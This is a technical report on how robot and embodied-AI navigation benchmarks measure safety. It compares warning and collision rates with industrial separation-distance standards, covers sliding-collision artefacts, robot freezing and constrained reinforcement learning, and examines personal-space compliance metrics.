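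The collision formula also fails when an agent turns but never moves forward, because $F_i$ is zero and the run has no collision rate. An evaluator must either leave out the run or score it as zero, and scoring it as zero rewards the agent for staying in place.

### Low rates from agents that hardly move

Li and colleagues point out that a low warning rate can reflect limited forward movement instead of caution. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest collision rate in the first table and a lower warning rate than Gemini, but it reached only 20 of its 96 goals. Its low rates may come partly from good avoidance and partly from not getting far enough to meet many workers.

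Runs with little progress are common in this benchmark. Of the 1,047 recorded runs by the eleven language models, 776 ended outside the 2 m success radius. Li and colleagues classified 211 of those 776 (27%) as making limited net progress towards the goal. They assigned the labels afterwards from the paths, so the labels describe what the agents did but not why.

On one route, GPT-5-Mini reached a rack and got stuck, and 91% of its actions were turns. By definition, the safety limit depends on the commanded distance, so it shrinks to 0.4 m for a turn, which commands no forward movement. A rack 1 m ahead would trigger a warning on every forward step but not on any turn. An agent that spins in place in front of an obstacle can have a very low warning rate despite failing to deal with the obstacle.

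The shorter limit makes some sense, since an agent that turns on the spot cannot hit a rack 1 m away. It is harder to defend when a forklift is approaching the agent.

### What the warnings miss

The definitions don't include the obstacle's speed. Suppose a step represents one second, the agent has a command to move 1.5 m, and a forklift 2.5 m ahead is approaching at 2 m/s. The forklift is outside the 1.9 m limit, so the frame is not a warning, yet the two would together cover 3.5 m in that second and meet well before the step ends. A worker 1.7 m ahead triggers a warning every time, even when walking away. Time to collision accounts for these differences in speed.

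The depth image also covers only what is in front of the agent, so a worker beside it or a vehicle behind it cannot trigger a warning, however close they are. The warehouse robot from the first section, which passed within 20 cm of a worker, would have received a warning if the worker was already in the forward region when the evaluator took a frame. If the worker stepped out between two frames and was level with the robot by the second, no warning would have been recorded. With steps of 1.5 m, this could easily happen.

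Collision detection has a related gap because the evaluator checks for collisions only after forward commands. If a forklift drives into an agent that is standing still or turning, the evaluator does not record a collision. As with passive safety in the first section, an agent can therefore stop in the middle of a forklift lane without a penalty, unless the forklift is close enough in front of it to trigger a warning.

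The warning rate also doesn't reflect how long a model takes to respond, because the simulated warehouse stands still while the model chooses its next move. Li and colleagues list this pause among the benchmark's limitations. A model that takes five seconds to answer gets the same warning rate as one that makes the same choices in a tenth of a second. In a real warehouse, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 8 m in those five seconds.

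### How industry sets the distance

Engineers who install robots near people have long needed a safety distance that accounts for speed and reaction time. In speed-and-separation monitoring, the system tracks the gap between the robot and any person, and slows or stops the robot before the gap becomes too short. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement with three zones. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the outer zone, slows when they enter the middle zone, and stops when they reach the inner zone.

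The shortest gap allowed is the protective separation distance from the first section, $S_p$. In its usual form, the formula is:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person moves towards the robot while it reacts and brakes. At a constant speed $v_h$, this is $v_h(T_r + T_s)$, where $T_r$ is the robot's reaction time and $T_s$ its stopping time.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, or $v_r T_r$ at a constant speed $v_r$.
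- $S_s$ is how far the robot moves while braking.
- $C$ is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the margins for error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

According to *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the distance applies to every person in the shared workspace and to every moving part of the robot that could hurt somebody. It applies equally to people behind and in front of the robot, so it covers a much wider area than IndustryNav's forward region.

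The formula first appeared in ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. The current source is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), or ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers speed-and-separation monitoring in clause 5.14.5 and the separation distance in Annex L. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new documents and found that the calculation is now a binding part of the standard, whereas the 2016 document supplemented it.

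*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) works through the formula for the UR10e, a robot arm designed to work near people. The arm has a top speed of 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds, and takes another 100 milliseconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the default when the system does not measure human speed, covers 16.6 cm in those 104 milliseconds. The arm moves 2 cm before it starts to brake and another 5 cm while braking. The total is 23.6 cm, before adding $C$ and the uncertainty in the person's position, which depend on the sensors.

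That example is probably optimistic. An arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 100 milliseconds travels 25 cm, not 5 cm, which would raise the total to about 44 cm. The 5 cm may be a separate setting that the arm can only meet at lower speeds. The reaction time of 4 milliseconds also covers only two cycles of the arm's control loop, and a camera system that has to recognise a person would need much longer.

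The distances for other machines are very different. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) reports about 0.8 m for a smaller arm, the UR3, moving at 0.5 m/s. The heavy industrial arm that Podgorelec and colleagues studied needed up to 2.97 m. No single fixed limit, such as the 1 m in the first version of IndustryNav, would suit all three machines.

### The two distances side by side

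A rough calculation shows where the IndustryNav limit would be too short or too long by the industrial formula. A hypothetical warehouse robot drives at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.4 seconds to react, and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.5 seconds. Reach and measurement error together add 0.2 m to the distance it needs. When the robot turns on the spot, it can stop at once.

| Situation | IndustryNav limit | Protective separation distance |
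|---|---|---|
| Robot drives forward, worker approaches at 1.6 m/s | 1.9 m | 2.6 m |
| Robot drives forward, system measures that the worker is standing still | 1.9 m | 1.2 m |
| Robot turns on the spot, worker approaches at 1.6 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.8 m |

In the first case, the required distance includes 1.44 m for the worker's movement, 0.6 m for the robot's reaction, just under 0.4 m for its braking, and a fixed margin. A worker 2.2 m away is too close by the industrial formula but would not trigger a warning in IndustryNav. In the second case, a worker standing still 1.7 m ahead triggers a warning, although that is about half a metre more than the formula requires.

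The second row depends on measuring the worker's speed. Without that measurement, the industrial system has to assume that the worker is approaching at 1.6 m/s, even if the worker is walking away. It therefore errs on the side of caution, while the IndustryNav limit can be too strict or too lenient.

Under the formula, a robot can also reduce the distance it must keep by slowing down. If the same robot drives at 0.5 m/s and its braking time shrinks in proportion, the distance for an approaching worker falls from 2.6 m to about 1.3 m. A slow enough robot can therefore pass people in a narrow aisle. In IndustryNav, the model chooses only a direction or a stop, and every forward command is about 1.5 m long, so an agent cannot improve its score by passing a worker slowly.

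An evaluator could build a warning rate on the industrial distance by counting every step on which the gap between the agent and a person is shorter than $S_p$. A simulator already holds the positions and speeds of all the workers, so this should not be difficult. Choosing the reaction time would be harder. If the robot had to wait two seconds for a vision-language model to answer, instead of 0.4 seconds, the distance in the first row would grow from 2.6 m to 7.6 m. Most steps of almost any trip through a busy warehouse would then count as warnings. That would be harsh but fairly realistic for a robot with no faster safety system underneath the model, and Li and colleagues consider the models they tested too slow to run directly on a robot.

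The two distances also have different purposes. The IndustryNav limit is used to score the run afterward, and crossing it has no effect on the agent. The protective distance is a condition for running the machine at all, and crossing it makes the robot stop. A well-built industrial system should therefore cross it very rarely, however often people walk nearby. A count of these crossings would mainly test the safety system. The number of times the robot stopped would show how often it and people got in each other's way.

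Applying the formula to a mobile robot is itself questionable. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot manufacturers, excludes applications involving mobile platforms. ISO 13855:2024, *Safety of machinery*, may fit a warehouse vehicle better. It added a "dynamic separation distance" for mobile applications where the direction of a person's approach is unknown. It also describes a safety function that maintains the distance by changing the machine's path as well as its speed, so a vehicle could steer away from a person instead of only braking.

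This standard applies only to people aged 14 and over, and it does not consider approaches such as running, jumping or falling. In the example above, a worker who runs at 3 m/s covers 2.7 m while the robot reacts and brakes, instead of 1.44 m. The robot would need about 3.9 m to stop in time, but a system set for walking pace would allow only 2.6 m.

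## Does reaching the goal mean the agent moved safely?

A robot that brushes a shelf on its way to a loading bay still counts as successful. *Successful but Unsafe*, published in October 2026, introduces VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that checks whether navigation agents touched anything on the way to their goals. The six published agents in its main test touched a wall or another obstacle in 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful episodes.

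### How VLN-SAFE works

The agents move through 3D scans of real buildings and follow written directions such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table". An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal, and fails if the agent hasn't done so after 500 actions. Seq2Seq and CMA are fairly simple neural networks from 2020. StreamVLN and OmniNav are vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into movements. ETPNav and ETP-R1 build a map of places as they go and choose which place to visit next.

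All six agents attempted the 1,839 episodes of R2R-CE, the main test. ETPNav and ETP-R1 also attempted 1,223 episodes of RxR-CE, which has longer routes.

The simulator, Habitat, stores a map of the floor area where a cylinder the size of the agent fits. If a forward step would take the agent off this map, Habitat shortens the step, and VLN-SAFE records a collision step. If Habitat's sliding setting is on, the agent is moved to a nearby point on the map, so an agent that walks into a wall at an angle slides along it. If the setting is off, the agent stays at or near where it was.

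Sliding is standard practice in this field. However, only three of the papers that the researchers surveyed state which setting they used.

The table gives the R2R-CE results. Collision-free success is the share of all episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without any contact.

| Agent | Success, sliding on | Share of successes with contact, sliding on | Collision-free success, sliding on | Success, sliding off |
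|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

OmniNav has the highest success rate but only the fourth-highest rate of collision-free success. Better navigation also hasn't reduced the share of successful runs that involve contact. ETP-R1 succeeds more than twice as often as CMA, but about two in five successful runs involve contact for both agents.

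In successful episodes with contact, the first contact typically came between 32% and 46% of the way through, depending on the agent, so not all contacts happened in the last tight stretch beside the goal. ETP-R1 averaged five collision steps in such an episode. On the longer routes of RxR-CE, 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes and 78.3% of ETPNav's contained contact.

### What happens when the agent cannot slide

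Turning sliding off lowered the success rate by 11.7 percentage points (Seq2Seq) to 36.1 points (OmniNav). On RxR-CE, ETPNav lost 34.6 points and ETP-R1 lost 39.5. A good part of the success in published results therefore depends on the simulator letting agents slide along obstacles they hit. A real robot can't be relied on to scrape along a wall and keep going.

Most of the loss came from episodes with contact. Between 44% and 91% of the successes that had involved contact became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of the collision-free ones. The setting makes no difference until the agent hits something, so the failures among collision-free successes are presumably due to chance in the agents' choices.

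The share of successes with contact can fall even when an agent isn't moving more safely. With sliding off, this share fell for five of the six agents. StreamVLN's dropped from 38.5% to 17.6%, but its collision-free success also dropped, from 34.4% to 22.8%, and collisions rose from 6.8% of its steps to 41.4%. Many of its episodes with contact had become failures, so they no longer counted among the successes. Collision-free success doesn't have this problem, because its denominator is all episodes.

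### Two tests for contact

Some navigation software can't access the simulator's record of collisions, so it infers contact when the agent tries to move forward but doesn't move. One version of this test reports contact only if the agent moves less than 0.1 mm. When agents could slide along obstacles, it reported no contact in 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes in which the simulator had registered contact.

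A near-zero-movement test misses collisions in which the agent slides along an obstacle, because the agent still moves. Suppose an agent pressed against a wall, heading at 30 degrees to it, tries to go forward 25 cm. It slides about 22 cm along the wall. The simulator records a collision because the agent moved less than the 25 cm it attempted, but the near-zero-movement test does not, because the agent moved far more than the 0.1 mm threshold.

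The share of ETP-R1's successes that involved contact is 41.7% under one test and 6.4% under the near-zero-movement test. A reader who saw only the lower figure would think the agent rarely touched anything. The near-zero-movement test is still useful for finding stuck agents, which is how the researchers use it.

IndustryNav's looser cutoff of 95% would detect more collisions, including this slide, in which the agent covers only 87% of the commanded distance. It would still miss a scrape at less than about 18 degrees, where the agent covers more than 95% of that distance.

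### Fewer collision steps, more collision events

The researchers also built a collision guard, a small program that checks each forward step before the agent takes it. The guard blocks a step if depth camera readings show that it would leave less than 5 cm of clearance, or if the same step from the same position has already failed. After blocking a step, the guard looks for a clear direction, turns the agent that way, moves it one step and returns control to the agent.

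With sliding off, the guard removed 62% to 98% of collision steps for the five agents tested on R2R-CE, and their success rates rose by 6.9 to 29.3 points. Most of the extra successes came from episodes in which the agent had previously been stuck. Safety and success need not conflict, because an agent that keeps pushing against a wall collides repeatedly and doesn't reach its goal. With sliding on, the guard barely changed success rates but raised collision-free success by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

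The guard's two checks have different effects. For ETP-R1 with sliding off, blocking only the repeated steps raised success from 50.5% to 57.6% but left collision-free success at 29.1%. Using only the depth check raised success less, to 52.9%, but raised collision-free success to 39.2%. Getting away from a wall after hitting it helps an agent reach the goal, but the episode still includes a collision.

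Adding the guard often increased collision events even as it reduced collision steps. For CMA, average collision steps per episode fell from 299.8 to 6.3, while collision events rose from 3.63 to 5.78. Without the guard, the agent pressed against the same obstacle for about 83 steps at a time, and each press counted as one event. With the guard, it touched something, turned, and often touched something else a few steps later. Each touch lasted about one step and counted as a separate event.

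CMA had more events with the guard than without it, so the event count alone would suggest that the guard had made CMA worse. However, between 51% and 71% of the remaining events came within 12 actions of another event. When the researchers merged these, every agent had fewer events with the guard than without it.

### What VLN-SAFE leaves out

The buildings in VLN-SAFE contain no people or moving objects. A collision means only that the simulator shortened a step. The collision count does not account for force or speed, so brushing against a curtain counts the same as hitting a glass cabinet hard. The researchers have not tested the guard on a physical robot.

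Collision rates can be much higher on a real robot than in simulation. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues) trained an image-based navigation model in simulated homes and offices, and it had 31 collisions per kilometre in unfamiliar simulated buildings. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of model, also trained only on simulated data, had 196 per kilometre. The real trial had only 20 episodes and took place in different buildings, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large enough that simulated collision rates are a poor guide to real ones.

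### The freezing robot problem

An agent can also avoid collisions by doing very little, as some may have done in IndustryNav. Crowd-navigation researchers call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) explains that when a crowd is complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though a person could usually get through.

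One might expect better predictions to solve this. If the robot is unsure where people will go, it has to keep clear of everywhere they might be, and that area grows quickly. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that uncertainty is not the main cause. Suppose the robot knows exactly where each of $n$ people will walk. The cost of a path $f^{R}$ for the robot is then

$$J(f^{R}) = c\left(f^{R}, \bar{z}^{1}, \dots, \bar{z}^{n}\right)$$

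where $\bar{z}^{i}$ is the path of person $i$, and $c$ adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. The room stays the same size as $n$ grows, so the fixed paths fill more and more of it, and even the best remaining path gets worse. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder is enough to force the robot into a long detour, although in practice they would probably let it through.

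The weak point is the assumption that people's paths are fixed. People in crowds make room for each other, and a planner that leaves this out predicts how they would move if they couldn't see the robot. Trautman's model predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate prediction for each, then gives a low probability to any combination of paths in which any two come too close. The robot can then plan to use a gap that doesn't exist yet, because the model predicts that people will open one.

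Expecting people to get out of the way is obviously dangerous. Trautman considers a model in which everybody yields to the robot and rejects it as overaggressive. In the joint model, the robot yields too. If somebody keeps walking straight ahead, the robot's new observations outweigh its expectation that they will make room, and it goes around them.

### Freezing in a university cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this idea in a cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 m through the crowd. An operator stopped it if it came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe. They recorded 488 runs with five ways of controlling the robot, including a human with a remote control.

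A planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63%). The version of the cooperative planner that also estimated where people were heading was unsafe in 21 of 108 (19%), but a larger share of its runs were in thin crowds. Adjusting its results to match the other planner's mix of crowd densities raises its unsafe rate to about 32%, which is about half the other planner's rate instead of less than a third.

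The noncooperative planner's failures show that avoiding people is not always safe. The planner had trouble finding a path through the crowd, so it tried to move the robot along the walls of the test area, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that without risking a collision.

A third planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped whenever a collision looked possible. This design made it safe in every run. When the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward and waited for people to leave, so none of its runs had an average density above that level. Its perfect safety record therefore doesn't cover the crowds that were hardest for the other planners.

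### Later work on freezing

*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) argues that the original definition is too narrow because it describes only very dense crowds. It cites earlier results in which performance became three times worse as density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, before the robot literally froze. Its main example is a robot and a person approaching a doorway from opposite sides. The doorway is wide enough for both, but if the robot expects the person to walk straight through the middle, it gets out of the way unnecessarily, because the person would have moved over slightly, as people do.

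*Frozone* (2020) describes a system for reducing freezing without relying on people to cooperate. It predicts which pedestrians could leave the robot stuck and steers the robot away from the area around them. The system is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre. In *L2B* (2020), the robot can instead ask people to clear a path. This may improve both its success rate and its collision rate, but it shifts some of the effort to pedestrians, which neither rate measures.

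Evaluators usually use the timeout rate to detect freezing. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) defines this rate as the share of episodes in which the robot fails to reach the goal within 30 seconds, and attributes most timeouts to freezing. But a robot that stands still for 15 seconds and arrives after 28 does not count as a timeout. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports a separate freezing frequency, which can detect such pauses even when the robot reaches the goal.

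Robots that learn by trial and error often have the opposite fault of colliding rather than freezing. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a service robot to cross a 10 m square room full of simulated pedestrians. Across 30,000 test episodes, fewer than 0.5% timed out at any crowd size, so the robot would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark that measured only freezing. But it hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five people in the room and 17.4% with ten.

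The training rewards probably explain part of this. The robot received 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for either a collision or a timeout. Suppose it can try a gap that carries a probability $p$ of a collision and otherwise leads to the goal. The expected reward for trying is $50(1-p) - 50p$, or $50 - 100p$, while waiting until time runs out earns −50. On these rewards alone, the robot should try the gap even if a collision is 90% likely, because an expected reward of −40 is better than −50. The trained robot took less risk than this calculation suggests, because other parts of the reward discourage it from getting close to people and the training method handles timeouts differently from collisions. Malmir and colleagues discuss how giving collisions and timeouts the same penalty can reduce safety.

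Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested a robot in much denser crowds, with up to 21 pedestrians in a simulated 3 m by 3 m area. The robot reached the goal in more than 99% of episodes, but its collision-free success rate in randomly moving crowds was 86%, so in at least 13% of episodes it reached the goal after touching somebody. They also tested ORCA, an older method that calculates which velocities avoid a collision if everyone does their share of the avoiding. ORCA stayed safe but froze much more often.

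### Keeping a separate total for harm

The rewards in the *TASC* experiment combine progress and collisions into a single sum, so enough progress can make up for a collision. Safe reinforcement learning, a branch of trial-and-error training, keeps a separate total for harm. At each step $t$, the agent receives a reward $r_t$ for progress and a cost $c_t$ for anything unsafe. The goal of training is to find a way of acting, or policy $\pi$, that solves

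$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

The agent should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its average total cost per episode at or below a limit $d$, and extra reward does not make up for exceeding that limit. If each collision has a cost of 1 and $d$ is 0.1, the agent may have at most one collision per ten episodes on average.

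A common method is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. During training, the weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Designers have to choose the limit, but they don't have to decide in advance how many points to deduct for a collision.

An agent can exceed the collision limit it was trained with. In RVN-Bench, a simulated robot has to reach up to 32 goals in a row, and a collision ends the episode as a failure. Lee and colleagues trained one agent with this method, counting each collision as 1 and setting the limit at 0.0001. In unfamiliar buildings, it had 13.7 collisions per kilometre, or one every 73 m, which is a few hundred steps. This is far above the limit whether collisions are counted per step or per episode. An agent trained in a similar way without the limit did only slightly worse, with 15.5 collisions per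 kilometre.

Better information about distance made more difference. The best agent in the main comparison, which also used distance estimates, had 3.6 collisions per kilometre and reached its first goal in 92.8% of episodes, compared with 80.5% for the agent with the limit. A similar agent given exact distances from the simulator had 1.8 collisions per kilometre and reached its first goal in 94.0% of episodes. As with the collision guard, safety and success improved together, but this is partly because an agent that collides in RVN-Bench cannot go on to reach its goal.

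### Asking an agent to be careful

Sometimes safety does come at the expense of success, as in *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tests household tasks such as cooking noodles or putting an apple on a plate. Its hazards include fire and contamination, but it does not test collisions. The benchmark has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks, and each risk has a condition that the agent must meet at a particular time. For example, the agent must wipe a dirty plate before putting the apple on it. Wiping the plate afterwards leaves the kitchen in the same final state but doesn't count as safe.

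Besides the success rate, which ignores safety, Lu and colleagues report two main measures:

- Safe success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent achieves the goal and also meets every safety condition that came into force. It is the household counterpart of collision-free success.
- Safety recall is the share of conditions in force that the agent meets, whether or not it finishes the task.

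One study tested 16 vision-language models, first with a general reminder to consider hazards and then with an instruction to list the risks before planning. With the second prompt, the agents met more safety conditions but finished fewer tasks. The paper reports that safety recall rose by 9.3% on average and task success fell by 9.4%. Averaging its published results for individual models instead gives a rise of 8.6 percentage points in recall and a fall of 12.2 points in success.

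The average safe success rate across the 16 models barely changed, from 21.6% with the general reminder to 21.3% with the stronger prompt. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had its success rate fall from 81.3% to 53.8%, while its safe success rate stayed at 33.8%. The share of its successes that were safe therefore rose from 42% to 63%, even though it completed no more tasks safely than before.

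Safety recall can also improve when an agent does less. For example, the condition that the agent must turn off the stove applies only after it has turned the stove on. If the agent never starts cooking, it can't break this condition, and the calculation leaves the condition out.

The conflict varied by model. With the stronger prompt, the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only 3.8 points, and its safe success rate rose from 42.5% to 52.5%. When Lu and colleagues told the agents exactly which conditions to meet, GPT-4o succeeded in 76.3% of tasks and did so safely in 67.5%, so it could usually work safely once it knew the hazards. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better, but the example shows why an evaluator should not report safety recall alone.

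### How to report success and safety together

Suppose three agents each run the same 100 episodes. The first pushes through gaps and usually reaches the goal. The second often freezes. The third never moves and has no collisions.

| Outcome | Bold | Timid | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without contact | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| Reached the goal with contact | 36 | 2 | 0 |
| Failed without contact | 4 | 50 | 100 |
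| Failed with contact | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The bold agent has a much higher success rate than the timid one (90% versus 50%), but it also makes contact in far more episodes (42% versus 2%). The parked agent has the lowest contact rate.

On **collision-free success**, the bold agent scores 54%, the timid agent 48% and the parked agent 0%. An agent can't score well by standing still or by crashing its way to the goal, which makes this the best single metric for many purposes. But it gives a collision the same weight as a freeze, so the ranking hardly reflects that the bold agent made contact in 42 episodes and the timid agent in only two. That might be fine if the contacts were with chairs, but most people would choose the timid agent if they were with hospital patients.

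Collision-free success also depends on route length, because a longer trip gives the agent more chances to touch something. Rates from short and long routes therefore aren't comparable. Route length may also be one reason so few successes on RxR-CE were free of contact.

**Side-by-side reporting** gives the two rates separately, as RVN-Bench does with its success rate and its collisions per kilometre. The bold agent has 90% success and contact in 42% of episodes, while the timid agent has 50% and 2%. These figures rank the agents only if one is better on both, so otherwise the reader has to decide how many arrivals are worth one episode with contact. Per 100 episodes, the bold agent has 40 more arrivals and 40 more episodes with contact, so the two agents tie if one episode with contact cancels out one arrival. A reader who thinks contact is worse than that would prefer the timid agent. Some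 driving benchmarks build this judgement into a single score.

**A limit on collisions** rules out any agent that collides in more than a set share of episodes, then ranks the rest by success. With a limit of 5%, the bold agent is ruled out and the timid agent ranks first. With a limit of 50%, both qualify and the bold agent ranks first. The parked agent meets any limit, so a limit is useful only alongside a measure of success. It suits cases where someone can say in advance how much contact is acceptable. Its drawback is that it treats agents just above and just below the limit very differently, even though the difference between 5% and 6% of 100 episodes is a single episode.

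An evaluator can use all of these approaches, because each needs only the four counts in the table. VLN-SAFE breaks its results down this way. The counts also separate failures with contact from failures without it, which a success rate combines. Six of the bold agent's ten failures involved contact, so it needs to learn to avoid obstacles. The timid agent failed 50 times without any contact, so it needs to learn when it is safe to go.

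## How close to a person is too close?

A robot can finish a run without touching anyone and still pass close enough to alarm people. Researchers try to detect this with personal-space measures, which are based on the distance between the robot and the nearest person.

Most of these measures go back to the anthropologist Edward Hall, who described how much space people keep between each other. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual outer limits as 0.45 m for the intimate zone, 1.2 m for the personal zone and 3.6 m for the social zone, with everything beyond that public. FLUX's collision limit of 0.45 m comes from Hall's intimate zone.

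The simplest measure is minimum distance, the smallest gap between the robot and any person during a run, but it doesn't show how long the robot stayed close. Zone time is the share of the run that the robot spent in each of Hall's zones around the nearest person. If a 60-second run includes 3 seconds in the intimate zone and 9 in the personal zone, the shares are 5% and 15%. Personal space compliance uses a single distance threshold and gives the share of the run that the robot spent farther away than that.

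Some newer papers use 0.5 m instead of Hall's 0.45 m. Their definitions give no source for this figure, and it may be Hall's rounded up. Hall's figures also describe distances between people. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) point out in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* that the zones differ when one party is a robot, yet many researchers still apply Hall's zones unchanged.

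### One name, opposite scores

Papers differ in which side of the threshold they count. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* defines "social compliance" as the percentage of time that the robot spends inside a person's zone, so lower is better. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) defines "space compliance" as the share of the trajectory on which the robot is more than 0.5 m from everyone, so higher is better. *SONG* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also counts the time outside the zone. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) uses the name "space compliance" for the share of the trajectory on which the robot is less than 1.2 m from a person.

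Suppose a robot stays exactly 0.8 m from the nearest person for a whole run.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Social compliance, *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* | Time within 0.45 m | 0% |
| Space compliance, Van Der Meer and colleagues | Trajectory beyond 0.5 m | 100% |
| Personal space compliance, Huang and colleagues | Steps at 0.5 m or more | 100% |
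| Space compliance, Jafari and colleagues | Trajectory within 1.2 m | 100% |

The first three scores all mean that the robot never came too close, while the last means that it was inside the personal zone the whole time. Subtracting a score from 100% reverses whether higher is better, but it doesn't convert a score based on a 1.2 m threshold into one based on a 0.5 m threshold.

### High compliance without good navigation

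Van Der Meer and colleagues tested ten planners in simulated corridors, doorways and crowds. DRA-MPPI, which avoids paths with a high estimated risk of collision, had the highest space compliance, 93.5%, but ran out of time in 18.5% of episodes. It froze when its estimates of where people would go became too uncertain. SARL*, an older learned planner, had 92.3% compliance but hit walls or other obstacles in 23.2% of episodes. One of the researchers' own agents had the highest success rate, 95.1%, and 87.9% compliance.

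The agents' training may explain part of that lower score. In training, they lost points for coming within 0.2 m of a person, but the evaluation sets the limit at 0.5 m. Passing someone at 0.3 m therefore brought no penalty in training but lowered the compliance score.

A robot can keep more distance from people without succeeding less often. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation*, researchers trained one simulated robot with an added penalty for moving into people's zones. Its time within 0.45 m of people fell from 11.1% to 6.6%, and its success rate rose from 83% to 87%. When they made the penalty much heavier, the robot kept even further away but succeeded less often, because it avoided narrow gaps it could have used.

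The SONG results show that a compliance score can be very misleading on its own. Huang and colleagues tested navigation models in photorealistic simulated buildings, where people walk along fixed paths and don't react to the robot. Five human operators also drove the robot by remote control, using only its camera view and the relative position of the goal. The table gives some of the results. The NavDP model was trained in simulation, and the NoMaD model was trained on recordings of real robots.

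| Agent and difficulty | Success | Failed by hitting a person | Steps at 0.5 m or more | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavDP, easy | 12.5% | 47.5% | 96.9% | 0.71 m |
| Human operators, easy | 95.5% | 2.5% | 90.8% | 0.80 m |
| NavDP, hard | 3.0% | 34.0% | 96.3% | 0.46 m |
| NoMaD, hard | 3.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 1.13 m |
| Human operators, hard | 80.0% | 18.5% | 85.2% | 0.52 m |

On the easy episodes, NavDP hit somebody in nearly half the runs and still had a better compliance score than the human operators. This is possible because the robot spends so little time too close to a person before it hits them. The robot moves at up to 0.5 m/s and the people at up to 1 m/s, so when they meet head on at top speed, they close the last half metre in a third of a second. If the collision ends a 60-second run, the robot has complied for 99.4% of it.

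NoMaD kept the largest minimum distance from people on the hard episodes and hit nobody. But it failed in 96% of them by hitting walls and furniture, so it probably seldom got as far as the people. The human operators got through the crowds, which meant passing close to people, and they had the lowest compliance of all. Their score shows roughly how much personal space a competent driver can leave on those routes.

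### Do the measures match people's judgement?

A robot could keep to every threshold and still bother people. To check for this, *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics of a robot's movement with people's survey ratings. The researchers recorded a wheeled robot among people in a laboratory, with cameras tracking everyone's position. They ran each of eight scenarios, such as passing in a corridor or crossing paths with three people, three times with different controller settings.

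The researchers turned the runs into animations seen from above. Seventy people in Italy, Spain and France rated them from 1 to 5 on unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how well the robot anticipated collisions. For each run, the team also computed eleven measures:

- time to goal, path length, average speed and total change of heading;
- the distance to the nearest person, averaged over the run;
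- the share of time in each of Hall's four zones;
- "social work", in total and per second, which estimates how strongly the robot and the people disturb each other's movement.

Distance to the nearest person, time in the intimate zone and time to goal correlated best with the ratings. The social work measure did not correlate well with any single rating, even though it combines distance with speed and direction. Only time to goal had a clear correlation with the smoothness ratings. Total change of heading did not, although it should reflect smoothness because a robot that weaves keeps turning.

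Trepella and colleagues then tested whether all eleven measures together would sort the runs as the raters did. A clustering program split the 24 runs into two groups by their ratings, then split them again by their measures. The researchers compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index:

$$ARI = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}$$

Here $R$ is the share of pairs of runs on which the groupings agree, meaning that both put the two runs together or both keep them apart. $E$ is the share of agreement expected by chance. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, 0 means they agree no better than chance, and a negative value means they agree slightly worse than chance.

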